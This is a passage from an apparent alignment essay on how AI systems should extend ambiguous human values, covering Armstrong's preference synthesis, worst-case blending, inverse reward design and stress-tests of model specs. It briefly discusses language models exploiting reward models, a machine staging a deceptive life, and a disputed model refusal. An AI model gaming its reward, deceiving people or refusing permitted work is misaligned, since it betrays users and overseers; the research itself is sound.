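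Trammell proved that this works whenever a person considers a finite number of theories and four conditions hold. Each theory must give an answer in every case, and small changes in the values it starts from must produce only small changes in its answer. The same theories must apply at every level. If the answers from the level below differ, each theory's answer must fall strictly between the highest and lowest of them.

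The result still depends on the theories. If we replace the cautious theory with a bolder one that takes the midpoint between the average and the highest value, *m* approaches 5/3 and the dream wins. A theory that always takes the lowest value breaks the last condition, and Trammell calls such theories "stubborn". If someone has 1 per cent confidence in this theory and 99 per cent in the average, each level brings the average 1 per cent closer to 1, and *m* eventually falls to 1. If they also have some confidence in a theory that always takes the highest value, the range never narrows. Trammell admits to being unable to rule out stubborn theories.

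The choice of scale can also prevent the process from settling on an answer. MacAskill devised an example in which someone rescales the values of two acts after each level, and the acts keep swapping places forever. Trammell replies that all the levels must share one scale. Anyone combining this approach with Armstrong's synthesis therefore could not normalise the preferences afresh at each level.

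Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem applies only to someone who has opinions about the relevant quantity. A person who thinks *m* is equally likely to be 1 or 2 can reach 4/3, but most people who want simple values have never assigned probabilities to anything like *m*.

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, proposes that no level should be final. *Learning Normativity* describes norms as the result of complex negotiation between people rather than of maximising a fixed set of values. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that nobody knows how to write a perfect loss function (the measure of error that a learning system tries to reduce) at any level. The system should therefore learn what people value, how to learn what they value, how to improve that learning, and so on, all at once. People can give explicit feedback on only a few levels, so the system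 has to apply what it learns on one level to others.

For instance, someone might tell a machine that it overestimated their liking for simple plans when it booked their holiday. The machine could plan the next holiday differently. It could also conclude that it tends to overestimate people's wish for simplicity, which would lower *m*. One reader of the proposal doubted that this second step would work well, because advice about how to judge one case may not apply to another. The proposal usefully leaves every conclusion open to correction. But when the machine must choose between the dream and the ordinary life, it has to act on its current estimate, which depends partly on how its designers let what it learns at one level change its conclusions at another.

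### The designer's settings

Designers' value judgements can look technical, as in Armstrong's clickbait example. In the synthesis, they can be even harder to notice because they look like arithmetic. In each row of the table below, the person's preferences have weights of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. In the second and third rows, the person also has a wish for simplicity with a strength of 0.4.

| Setting | Dream | Ordinary life |
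|---|---|---|
| No wish for simplicity | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Simplicity multiplies A's weight by 1.4 | 9.8 | 10.08 |
| Simplicity adds 0.4 to A's weight | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| No wish for simplicity, but both scales run from 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The last row uses Armstrong's normalisation, which sets the gap between the best and worst achievable outcomes to 1 on every scale. If the dream and the ordinary life are the only achievable outcomes, the dream is best on A and the ordinary life is best on B, so the candidate with more weight wins. If the week of illness from the training cases is also achievable, the scale for A has to stretch further to include it, and the ordinary life wins again. The choice between the dream and the ordinary life therefore depends on whether the machine could also have made the person ill, which people would not expect.

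Armstrong told AXRP that a handwritten rule against wireheading, if it worked, would be as valid as one the machine extrapolated from people's values, and that designers could test such rules by comparing their outcomes. This test is reasonable for wireheading because nearly everyone agrees on which outcome is bad. Designers can't use it to decide whether simplicity should add or multiply, because people disagree about whether the dream is a bad outcome.

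The agenda also asks designers to keep their own views about the method separate from the person's. Designers should let the person's meta-preferences change the settings, or at least know when they are overriding those meta-preferences. Armstrong thinks some overriding may be inevitable because most people have not thought deeply about how to combine preferences.

Robinson's *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes epistemic solutions to moral disagreement, which aim at the truth, from political ones, such as a vote. Robinson argues that people can defend either kind on the same grounds, such as safety or fairness, and that choosing between them is itself morally risky. A designer faces a similar choice when one person's meta-preferences conflict. The designer can average them, which treats them like voters with equal rights, or ask which one is right, which assumes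 there is a fact about which one is right.

### Is there anything to discover?

Armstrong doesn't assume that a person's true values already exist. If they did, *m* would have a definite but unknown value, and better evidence would bring the machine closer to it. Some moral theories imply that there is a correct utility function, but he says that none of them provides an effective way to find it, and that it would be very dangerous to build a machine on the assumption that it was discovering one. He therefore describes the synthesis as a construction.

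Steiner argued in a comment that there are no "actual preferences" for the machine to check its answer against, and called this deeply counterintuitive but liberating. On this view, *m* has no true value, so nobody has failed to find it.

Some constructions can still be clearly bad. Steiner worries that a machine looking for human values in whatever model best predicts the world might conclude that "Charlie wants to emit CO2", since people emit it all day. Steiner proposes using a separate model in which human concepts are simple, even if it predicts less accurately. We can tell that the CO2 reading is wrong because nobody wants a machine to understand them that way. In the dream example, many people don't know how they want to be understood.

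Wei Dai objected that the approach takes a side in a dispute that philosophers haven't settled. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone prefers. If they are right, and the true theory is that only the total amount of pleasure matters, Dai would consider it terrible if people's syntheses allocated only a small fraction of the universe's resources according to that theory. Armstrong replied that moral realism seems less coherent to him the more he works on the subject, but that he would follow a specific theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it. He also said he didn't mind adding some realist assumptions, because he saw this as a small shift between adequate outcomes.

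Dai's fear that the method would lock in unreflective people's meta-preferences doesn't depend on moral realism. Armstrong says the synthesis should correct a person's factual errors but will reproduce their character, so a bigoted person will get a bigoted utility function. He chose utility functions because they are stable, but that stability would preserve a bad setting as well as a good one. If a designer sets *m* at 1.6 and the person decides a year later that they never cared that much about simplicity, a machine that treats its utility function as finished has no reason to change it.

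Dai hopes someone will work out how to do philosophy well, in a way that most philosophically sophisticated people find clearly right, as happened with the methods of mathematics and science. If no one does, Dai thinks global coordination will probably be necessary to keep competition from forcing anyone to fix human values too early. Armstrong expects values to stabilise soon anyway, once people can modify themselves, and prefers to begin with something adequate. He would like to leave room for moral growth and suggests letting values change within limits. But he says a setting that made someone gradually less selfish would feel like a cheat, because everyone would already know where it led.

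### Is an adequate answer enough?

Armstrong's main reply is that the synthesis doesn't need to produce a unique answer. *Resolving human values* defines a resolution as adequate if it doesn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous according to the person's current values, and if every strong value or meta-value strongly influences the result unless the person's other values strongly oppose it.

Armstrong thinks many different settings would meet these conditions, partly because people's preferences include some very general ones, such as not killing everyone, which pull the result away from catastrophe. He also thinks a capable machine should be able to recognise any failure that people would easily recognise. For example, a machine might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can see at once that this would be terrible, so Armstrong expects an intelligent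 machine to see it too.

He also argues that being undecided about a trade-off is often harmless. He told AXRP that most people have no definite view about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of the answers they might give would not lead to a world without art or a world without people. He also thinks a vast range of trade-offs between liberty and freedom from pain would produce very good worlds.

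These are good arguments about outcomes that nearly everyone rejects. A person's meta-preferences might leave *m* completely open and still rule out a world of total loneliness, because that world would score badly at every value of *m*. The argument from the *Mona Lisa* also works well when the machine can provide some of each good. But in the happiness example, the machine has to choose between two lives for one person, and a small change in *m* changes which life it chooses.

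Armstrong might answer that the machine should avoid the dream because it is so unfamiliar. He told the Future of Life Institute that he welcomes a hugely transformed future but not one in which "our moral categories start breaking down", because large losses seem more likely there than large gains. The agenda suggests a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme situations. With a 1-point penalty, the dream would win only if 7*m* − 1 exceeded 4.2*m* + 4.2, which raises the threshold for *m* from 1.5 to about 1.86. A large enough penalty would exclude the dream at any plausible *m*, but the choice would then depend on the designer's caution.

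It is also hard to say whether the dream meets the conditions for adequacy. It arguably meets the second condition even when it wins, because the dislike of illusion doubled B's weight and so strongly influenced the result. The first condition depends on whether the dream is disastrous by the person's current values. The person was undecided about this, and the machine's estimate of it depends on *m*.

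Armstrong recommends testing the synthesis in complicated toy environments, and the robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* would be a convenient place to start. The model gives the average strength of the robot's preferences and how much they vary with the wording of a question. Researchers could vary the strengths within those ranges, along with the order of the meta-preferences, the scales and the rule for combining preferences. They could then count how often the robot's behaviour changed.

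A test with people would show more. Researchers could collect each participant's preferences and meta-preferences, run the synthesis with hundreds of settings, and describe the outcomes to the participant without revealing which setting produced each one. Some cases would have to be ones that divide people, like the dream. If participants found nearly all their outcomes acceptable, the missing value of *m* would matter much less. If they often called an outcome disastrous even though the setting that produced it was as defensible as the others, the adequacy reply would fail for those cases.

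The participants would have to judge the outcomes themselves, because the problem might not show up in the machine's own scores. If *m* were equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2, the machine would choose the dream half the time. The dream's weighted total would be at least 83 per cent of the best available, even at *m* = 1, so a test based on those totals would show only a modest loss, even though the dream scores 0 on the scale for an endorsed life.

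## Does conservative blending avoid the choice?

Few people could say how much weight a wish for simple values should get, so a machine that needs that weight may never learn it. It could instead act on all the candidates together, which Armstrong calls becoming conservative across them. This seems to suit the happiness example, where the improved ordinary life (option Y) does fairly well on both candidates and the lasting dream (option X) fails on one. But whether the machine chooses Y depends on how it combines the scores.

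### Sums, minimums and logarithms

The simplest rule adds up an option's scores, multiplying each by a weight if one is supplied. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest score on any candidate is highest. Armstrong mentioned another rule on AXRP, adding the logarithms of the scores. Because log *a* + log *b* = log *ab*, this ranks options in the same order as multiplying their scores, and an option that scores zero on any candidate comes last.

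The dream scores 10 on pleasant feeling (A) and 0 on an endorsed life (B). The ordinary life scores 6 and 7.

| Rule | X: dream | Y: ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 13 |
| Sum, with A's scale tripled | 30 | 25 |
| Worst case | 0 | 6 |
| Sum of logarithms | minus infinity | 3.74 |

Adding the scores favours the ordinary life, but tripling A's scores makes the dream win. Tripling them doesn't change the winner under the lowest-score or product rule, because the dream's lowest score is still 0, against 7 for the ordinary life, and its product is still zero. A machine using either rule therefore doesn't need to be given a figure for how much endorsement a certain amount of pleasure is worth.

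Multiplying the scores does require knowing where each scale starts. Suppose we add *c* to every score on B, just as converting Celsius to kelvin adds 273. The dream's product becomes 10*c* and the ordinary life's becomes 6(7 + *c*), so the dream wins when *c* is above 10.5. Under the worst-case rule, the dream wins when *c* is above 6.

The training cases could fix both the scale and the zero point, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer, but only if the trainers supplied numbers. A and B both give the week of illness a 2 and the evening with friends a 7, so tripling A or shifting B would break the match. People find it easier to say that the evening was better than the illness, and that remains true however anyone stretches or shifts the scales.

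Armstrong's normalisation, which gives every scale the same range, would remove the match between the scales even where one exists. Suppose the dream and the ordinary life are the only options, and the worst outcome on each scale scores 0. The dream then scores 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second, and the ordinary life scores 0 and 1, so all three rules give a tie.

### A robot that has never seen lava

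*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known use of the worst-case rule. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on maps of grass and dirt. She never thought of lava, so the function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through lava.

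The proposed robot instead treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she chose the function because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Her true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w*, and the robot estimates how probable each set of weights is:

*P*(*w* | Alice's function) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *φ* records the features of the routes that her function produces in training, and *β* is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. *Z*(*w*) corrects for weights that would make every route look good. Since the training maps contain no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect this calculation. The robot is left with many candidate rewards, some treating lava as harmless and others as disastrous. It samples from these and takes the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

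Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added lava, which covered 5 per cent of them. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Another version was a small case of splintering. Two sensors always agreed during training, but one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

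The method also worked when the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because Alice's function now scored the classifier's labels, while the candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw measurements.

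Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot's caution makes it avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer questions would be the main way to do better.

They also found that the worst-case rule needs a baseline. If we measure from the ordinary life, the dream scores +4 on A and −7 on B, so the ordinary life wins because it scores 0 on both. If we measure from the dream, the ordinary life scores −4 on A and +7 on B, so the dream wins. Whichever option is the baseline wins unless the other is better on every candidate.

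Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines, and the average of the training environment worked best. In the happiness example, the two training cases average 4.5 on both candidates. The ordinary life is above that on both, and the dream is 4.5 below it on B, so the ordinary life wins. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this baseline worked because their test maps were similar to their training maps. A lasting dream is not much like an evening with friends, so the baseline may not work as well here.

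A machine can also be cautious by penalising disagreement between candidate rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, compared the worst case of 100 sampled rewards with a rule that subtracts 100 times their variance. With a penalty that large, the ordinary life in the happiness example would total −18.5, because its scores have an average of 6.5 and a variance of 0.25. An idle machine that scored 0 on both candidates would total 0 and win, although the ordinary life is better on both. The worst-case rule can't make that mistake, because an option that is better on every candidate also has a better worst case.

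### Some of everything

Armstrong's main argument for blending is that people's values tend to have diminishing returns. For example, the first museum in a city adds more value than the tenth. He said on AXRP that this lets us combine preferences that might otherwise be impossible to combine.

Suppose a machine divides a budget between hospitals and museums, and nobody knows how much each should count. If value rises in proportion to spending, the machine will spend everything on whichever counts for slightly more. Now suppose value rises with the logarithm of spending, and hospitals have weight *w* and museums 1 − *w*. The total is

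*w* log *h* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *h*)

where *h* is the hospitals' share. The total is highest when *h* equals *w*. At a weight of 0.6 the museums get 40 per cent of the money, and at 0.9 they still get 10 per cent. A mistake about *w* changes the size of the museums but doesn't close them.

Resources can be shared in this way even between strange goals. Armstrong's example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. This goal is easy to combine with human flourishing, since a compromise can produce more of both.

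The argument is much weaker when the machine cannot provide some of each. One person can't have both a lasting dream and an ordinary life, though the machine could give them a chance of the dream. With a probability *p* of the dream, the expected scores are 6 + 4*p* on A and 7 − 7*p* on B. The lower of the two is highest when *p* is 1/11, at about 6.36, compared with 6 for the ordinary life alone. A machine that applied the worst-case rule to expected scores would therefore give the person a one-in-eleven chance of never waking up, which few people would call cautious.

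Blending can also make an agent do worse when the goals are compatible. In CoinRun, the "prudent" agent that pursued the average of two rewards got the coin less often than the agent whose reward a person had chosen. An agent can usually fetch the coin and then go to the wall, so these two goals conflict much less than the dream and the ordinary life do.

### A value and its opposite

Filan objected on AXRP that some candidates have nothing in common to blend. In his example, one extension always favours a high bank balance, while the other does so only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then favours a low one. After that point, every gain on the first is an equal loss on the second.

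The same thing happens in the happiness example if we include a reversed version of each candidate and let the machine do nothing:

| Option | A | B | A reversed | B reversed | Sum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: dream | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Y: ordinary life | 6 | 7 | −6 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the options have the same sum. Under the worst-case rule, doing nothing wins, and it would win against any improvement the machine could offer. Logarithms don't work with negative scores unless someone first shifts the zero point.

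Armstrong replied that conservative combination was "more a placeholder than a full method" and would not always work. He agreed that it fails for strictly opposed values, such as a goal of causing extreme suffering and a goal of human happiness. But he thought, for several reasons, that extending human values would rarely involve such opposites.

One was that a real reversal should leave some evidence in what people say or do. That is a good reason to give reversed candidates little weight, which is enough to limit their effect on a weighted sum. If B has a weight of 0.99 and its reverse has 0.01, the ordinary life scores 6.86 instead of 7. But the worst-case rule doesn't use weights, so the ordinary life would still score −7. Logarithms have a similar problem, because an option that scores zero on any candidate totals minus infinity, even if that candidate has a weight of one in a million.

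Armstrong also expected candidates that reverse the value to cancel out those that strengthen it. He compared this to waving his arm, which might cause a tsunami in three years or prevent one. We ignore both possibilities because neither is more likely than the other.

This reply doesn't help the worst-case rule, whatever its merits for averages. If we add a candidate on which endorsement counts three times as much, the ordinary life scores 21 on that candidate, but its lowest score is still −7. With logarithms, the candidates cancel only partly. Suppose B runs from 0 to 10 and its reverse scores 10 minus B's score. With just these two, the machine does best by aiming for a B score of 5. The tripled candidate acts as a second copy of B, because tripling only adds log 3 to every option. This raises the target to only about 6.7, so the machine would still deliberately hold back a third of what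 the person wants.

He last replied that people's meta-preferences would rule out such reversals, since hardly anyone wants their values to flip for no reason. This works for all three rules because it removes the bad candidates before the machine combines anything. But the machine would then be using meta-preferences to choose what goes into the blend, and the blend was supposed to work without them.

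The filter requires much less of people than the original choice did. Almost everyone can reject a value that flips at a certain date, even if they can't choose between A and B. If the filter had only absurd candidates to remove, blending would be a real advance.

However, opposed candidates can also be reasonable. Suppose a machine could extend a person's life to a thousand years. Someone who has always valued a long life might think that more years are always better, or that a life needs an end and the extra centuries would spoil it. The person may have no meta-preference that excludes either view. Under the worst-case rule, the machine does nothing and the person dies at the usual age. That outcome is better on the second view, so doing nothing isn't neutral. If the designer made the filter strict enough to remove one of the views, the filter would determine the choice.

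Armstrong was not worried by the number of candidates. He compared them to the atoms in a room, which physicists handle with statistics even though the number of arrangements is enormous. Averages become steadier as the number of atoms grows, but each extra candidate can only lower an option's worst-case value or leave it unchanged. A machine that gets better at producing candidates will therefore become more cautious unless its filter also improves.

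### What the blend leaves out

Leaving out a candidate has the opposite effect. The secretly staged life (option Z) scores 9 on both A and B. It beats the ordinary life by 18 to 13 on the sum, by 9 to 6 on the worst case and by 81 to 42 on the product. All three rules select it, and the result looks certain because the two candidates agree. Suppose we add informed endorsement as a third candidate, on which Z scores 0 and the ordinary life scores 7. The ordinary life then wins under every rule, though only by 20 to 18 on the sum.

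*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm can result when a machine's goal leaves out things a person cares about. The person cares about several attributes of the world, but the goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the goal will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower it further to raise one that the goal includes.

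One example is a system that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. If no score can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the neglected scores can fall below zero, the loss grows without limit the further they are allowed to fall.

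Diminishing returns make this worse. They make blending safe when all the candidates are present, but dangerous when one is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a set of conditions sufficient for unlimited loss, one of which is that each further increase in an attribute matters less relative to the resources it takes. The machine then keeps accepting larger and larger losses in what its goal omits in exchange for tiny gains in what the goal includes.

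They also looked for the safest policy when the machine might behave in the worst possible way between interventions. That policy was to switch the machine off immediately, which they call unsatisfying. They get better results by assuming that the machine doesn't waste resources, or that it holds every unmentioned attribute constant. If it holds those attributes constant, and a person keeps updating its goal to cover the attributes that currently matter most and least, it eventually reaches the best possible state. But the person has to know which attributes matter most, and someone torn between A and B doesn't know that.

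Developers face a version of this problem when they train language models. They often use a reward model, a network that has learned from human judgements to score answers. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers may train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This helps if the reward models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models overrates a certain kind of bad answer 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate the same answer in about one case in 100,000. If the mistakes come from the judgements they all learned from, all five will do so in one case in ten, and taking the lowest score won't help.

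Reward models for happiness are likely to share the mistake. In ordinary lives, people mostly know the truth about their friends and successes, so training data drawn only from such lives would contain little that distinguishes endorsement from informed endorsement. As with image classifiers, training more networks from different random starting points may only produce nearly identical ones.

### Knowing when to be cautious

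A machine that used the worst case for every decision would get very little done, so it needs a rule for when to be cautious. Some cautious designs have a fixed setting. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. Armstrong objects that such settings don't indicate how much caution a situation calls for. He wants a machine to become more conservative the more its reward splinters.

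This is sensible as long as the machine has the right candidates. With equal weights on A and B, the measure from *Reward splintering for AI design* gave 2 for the choice between the dream and the ordinary life. If the machine can also stage a false life, its best scores are 10 on A alone and 9 on B alone, which average 9.5. The staged life scores 9 on the mixture, so the measured splintering falls to 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the machine would be cautious about the dream but would stop being cautious once it could deceive the person completely.

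Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, proposes a similar plan in which an agent detects that its situation is unfamiliar or uncertain, then asks for help or takes a safe fallback. He argues that no reward function written in advance can remove the uncertainty, and notes that researchers have studied detection much more in image classification than in systems that act. His plan suits a robot facing lava, since Alice can tell it what lava is and stopping is usually safe. But a person who is undecided about the dream can't give the agent an answer, and someone would still have to say which fallback is safe.

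### Staying out of strange situations

A machine could also avoid creating situations in which a concept no longer clearly applies. Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* discusses a race of beings bred to want slavery. Once they exist, freeing them against their will seems to have little point, but it is unclear whether anyone should change the beings' desires. Armstrong thinks it would be better not to create them. Robots without consciousness could do the work instead, just as vat-grown meat would be better than an animal that wants to be eaten.

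Armstrong turns this into a general rule: a situation gets an automatic penalty when the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold, though other preferences can outweigh it. The dream would get this penalty because it separates pleasure from endorsement. Armstrong admits that the rule adds a meta-preference the person may not have and creates a bias towards the status quo. He thinks the bias is justified because people should be prudent when defining their values.

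One reader argued for the rule without appealing to a preference for caution. A machine that looks for the best option will tend to find ones it has overrated. Suppose ten strange options are each worth 5, and the machine is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by 3, independently of the others. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1,023 in 1,024. It will then choose an option it thinks is worth 8 over a familiar one that is worth 6. Underrating an option only means missing an opportunity, so it makes sense to guess low when in doubt. Asked about this four years later, Armstrong said he believed he agreed.

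The argument is convincing when an option has a real value that the machine may misjudge. It doesn't clearly apply to a person for whom there is no fact yet about how good the dream would be, because then the penalty only favours what is familiar. Another reader raised this worry by imagining a world where everyone is happy but nobody can conceive of liberty. People there might have no more reason to adopt our values than we have to adopt theirs. Armstrong answered that he was trying to synthesise the values people actually have now, so he gives those values special status.

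History suggests keeping the penalty small. Armstrong notes that the old associations of sexuality have already broken down, that those of gender are breaking down, and that people may be fine with such changes on reflection. The rule would also at first have penalized the heart surgery that separated a stopped heart from death. The benefit to patients would have outweighed a small penalty but perhaps not a large one.

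### Hedging when there is nothing to find out

People usually hedge because they don't know something, as when they take an umbrella in case it rains. But if there is no fact about whether A or B is the right successor to "happiness", there is no unknown fact to hedge against. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory in which compromise is sometimes forbidden in such cases.

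In his main example, a person called Alpha will enter a machine, and a person called Omega will come out. The machine changes people so much that there is no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment that costs a little now and will make Omega rich.

| Choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
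| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the expected values would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. When survival is indeterminate, there are no probabilities with which to calculate expected values. Williams proposes that an act is permissible only if it is best on at least one precise way of settling the question. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse, and he should pick between them at random. But he may not commit to following a coin toss, even for a small bonus, because that option would score +56 in the first column and −94 in the second, which is not the best score in either.

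Williams also describes a patient on the borderline between life and death. Doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If they merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could be a reasonable compromise. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, Williams's theory rules out the cheap treatment, because it isn't the best choice for either a living patient or a dead one.

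With only the dream and the ordinary life available, Williams's theory permits both, since each is best on one candidate. A machine that followed it would give the dream to about half of the undecided people it served. The result changes if we add option V, a hard life devoted to a cause the person fully endorses, which scores 2 on A and 9 on B. The ordinary life still wins under all three blending rules (the sum, the worst case and the logarithms), but it is the only option Williams's theory forbids, because the dream is best on A and V is now best on B.

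The theory is far from settled. Williams set out only to show how random choice could be rational, not to prove that it is. He mentions a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi that also starts with the options that are best on some reading, but then picks the one with the best worst case, which here would be V. In *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017), he says that philosophers have no agreed view of how indeterminacy should affect moral decisions, and he sorts the possible views into three families. One treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, which would make hedging reasonable again.

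Armstrong could also say that the ordinary life isn't a hedge. A person may care about both pleasure and endorsement, whatever the word "happiness" should mean, and Y gives them a good deal of each. This seems right for many people, and it explains why the cheap treatment looks pointless while the ordinary life doesn't. But then A and B are two values to balance rather than rival versions of one value, so the machine again needs a weight for each. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that such conflicts between values are cases of indeterminacy. If so, calling A and B two values doesn't avoid the problem.

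Waiting is easier to defend than compromise. In Adam Elga's puzzle, Alpha can earn a small bonus by deciding a little later. Applied directly, the theory rules out waiting for the same reason that it rules out the coin. Williams thinks this is the wrong advice, so he revises the calculation to assume, under each way of settling the question, that Alpha will later act on that answer. Waiting then scores +101 and −89, the best result in both columns.

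A machine could wait by giving the person the ordinary life and keeping the dream available. Suppose the person has 40 years left and enters the dream after one of them. On A, the 40 years average 9.9 instead of 10. The person can't leave a lasting dream to try the ordinary life, which is a good reason to begin with the ordinary life, regardless of where either scale starts. But at the end of the year someone still has to decide whether the person enters the dream, and if the machine keeps waiting, it will have chosen B.

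## Can written principles tell a language model how to extend its values?

Users bring language models new kinds of request every day, so the companies that run the models can't wait until someone settles how values extend. Some companies therefore write principles for their models, including advice for unforeseen cases. This advice resembles Armstrong's meta-preferences because it concerns how to apply other instructions. But it is written by the developer rather than the model's users, who may include both someone who hates illusions and someone who would love the lasting dream.

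A developer could write "extend each user's values in the way that user wants". The model would then again depend on users' own meta-preferences, which are difficult to find.

### Letter, spirit and rank

Anthropic published a new constitution for its language model Claude in January 2026. TechInformed reports that the earlier version was a list of standalone principles, and that the company now believes a model needs to understand the reasons behind them to use good judgement in new situations. In a statement in Fortune (2026), the company says models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

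Anthropic called Claude's constitution the final authority on how Claude should behave when it announced the document, and said that any other training or instruction should be consistent with "both its letter and its underlying spirit". *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) accepts that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in conversation, and quotes the constitution's aim of cultivating "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually".

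Requiring both letter and spirit works rather like the worst-case rule, because an instruction passes only if it is acceptable on both. This standard would keep the war memorial in Fuller's example out of the park, since the truck is still a vehicle. The standard is less useful when people are unsure what the spirit is. If a developer tells a model to care about users' happiness, the spirit of that instruction could be pleasant feeling (A) or an endorsed life (B).

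Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, relies more on a fixed order of priorities. The trade magazine THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) that the 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

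The difference is one of degree. Anthropic's document also ranks priorities, defines terms, separates strong duties from weak ones and sets a few absolute limits for high-stakes behaviour, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

A machine that applies a ranking strictly doesn't need a weight like *m*, the number that set how much a wish for simplicity should count. It compares the options on the first principle and uses the second only to break a tie. But the first principle also contains a concept that may need extending. Suppose that concept is human control, and someone knowingly asks for the lasting dream. If control means deciding what the machine does, the person has exercised it, and the dream ties with the improved ordinary life. If control means being able to stop the machine at any time, the dream loses,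 because nobody can do that from inside it. The ranking can settle such a case only after someone has decided how to extend its top principle.

### Three judges and one text

Researchers can test how far a text determines answers by giving it to several models and comparing their verdicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did this with the model spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.

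The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set two of these values against each other. For example, a user might ask for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the about 300,000 requests.

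That alone is weak evidence about any one text, because the companies train their models on different principles. So Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies check the answers of five OpenAI models against the full spec. The three checkers judged, by majority vote, that all five answers complied in 76.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 17.9 per cent of the scenarios where the five had disagreed strongly.

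The three judges also disagreed among themselves. Over 5,000 answers, each pair of judges gave the same verdict between 68 and 77 per cent of the time, which sounds better than it is. On average they flagged about 40 per cent of the answers as a problem, and judges who flagged 40 per cent at random would agree 52 per cent of the time. The real average was 72 per cent. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is therefore

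(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the disputed answers is a small case of splintering. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied with the spec, because everything in the curriculum was true. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately omitting two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. In most conversations, an answer that contains no falsehoods also omits nothing important, so these two readings of "factual" lead to the same verdict, but they led to different verdicts on this curriculum.

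In another case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing a passage in the spec that compares the model to a conscientious employee who can push back politely. Claude 4 Sonnet objected, citing an exception that lets the model transform users' own material. Both passages were relevant, but the judges disagreed over which one applied.

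A longer text doesn't necessarily help with this, since it also gives principles more chances to conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could serve either research or harm. Refusing goes against the spec's instruction to "assume best intentions", but answering may break a safety principle.

The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may agree more often. Still, Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the principles rather than oversights.

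When the text leaves a choice open, a model's training determines what the model chooses. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency. Written principles seem to leave much the same gap that Steiner found in examples.

### Telling a model how to read

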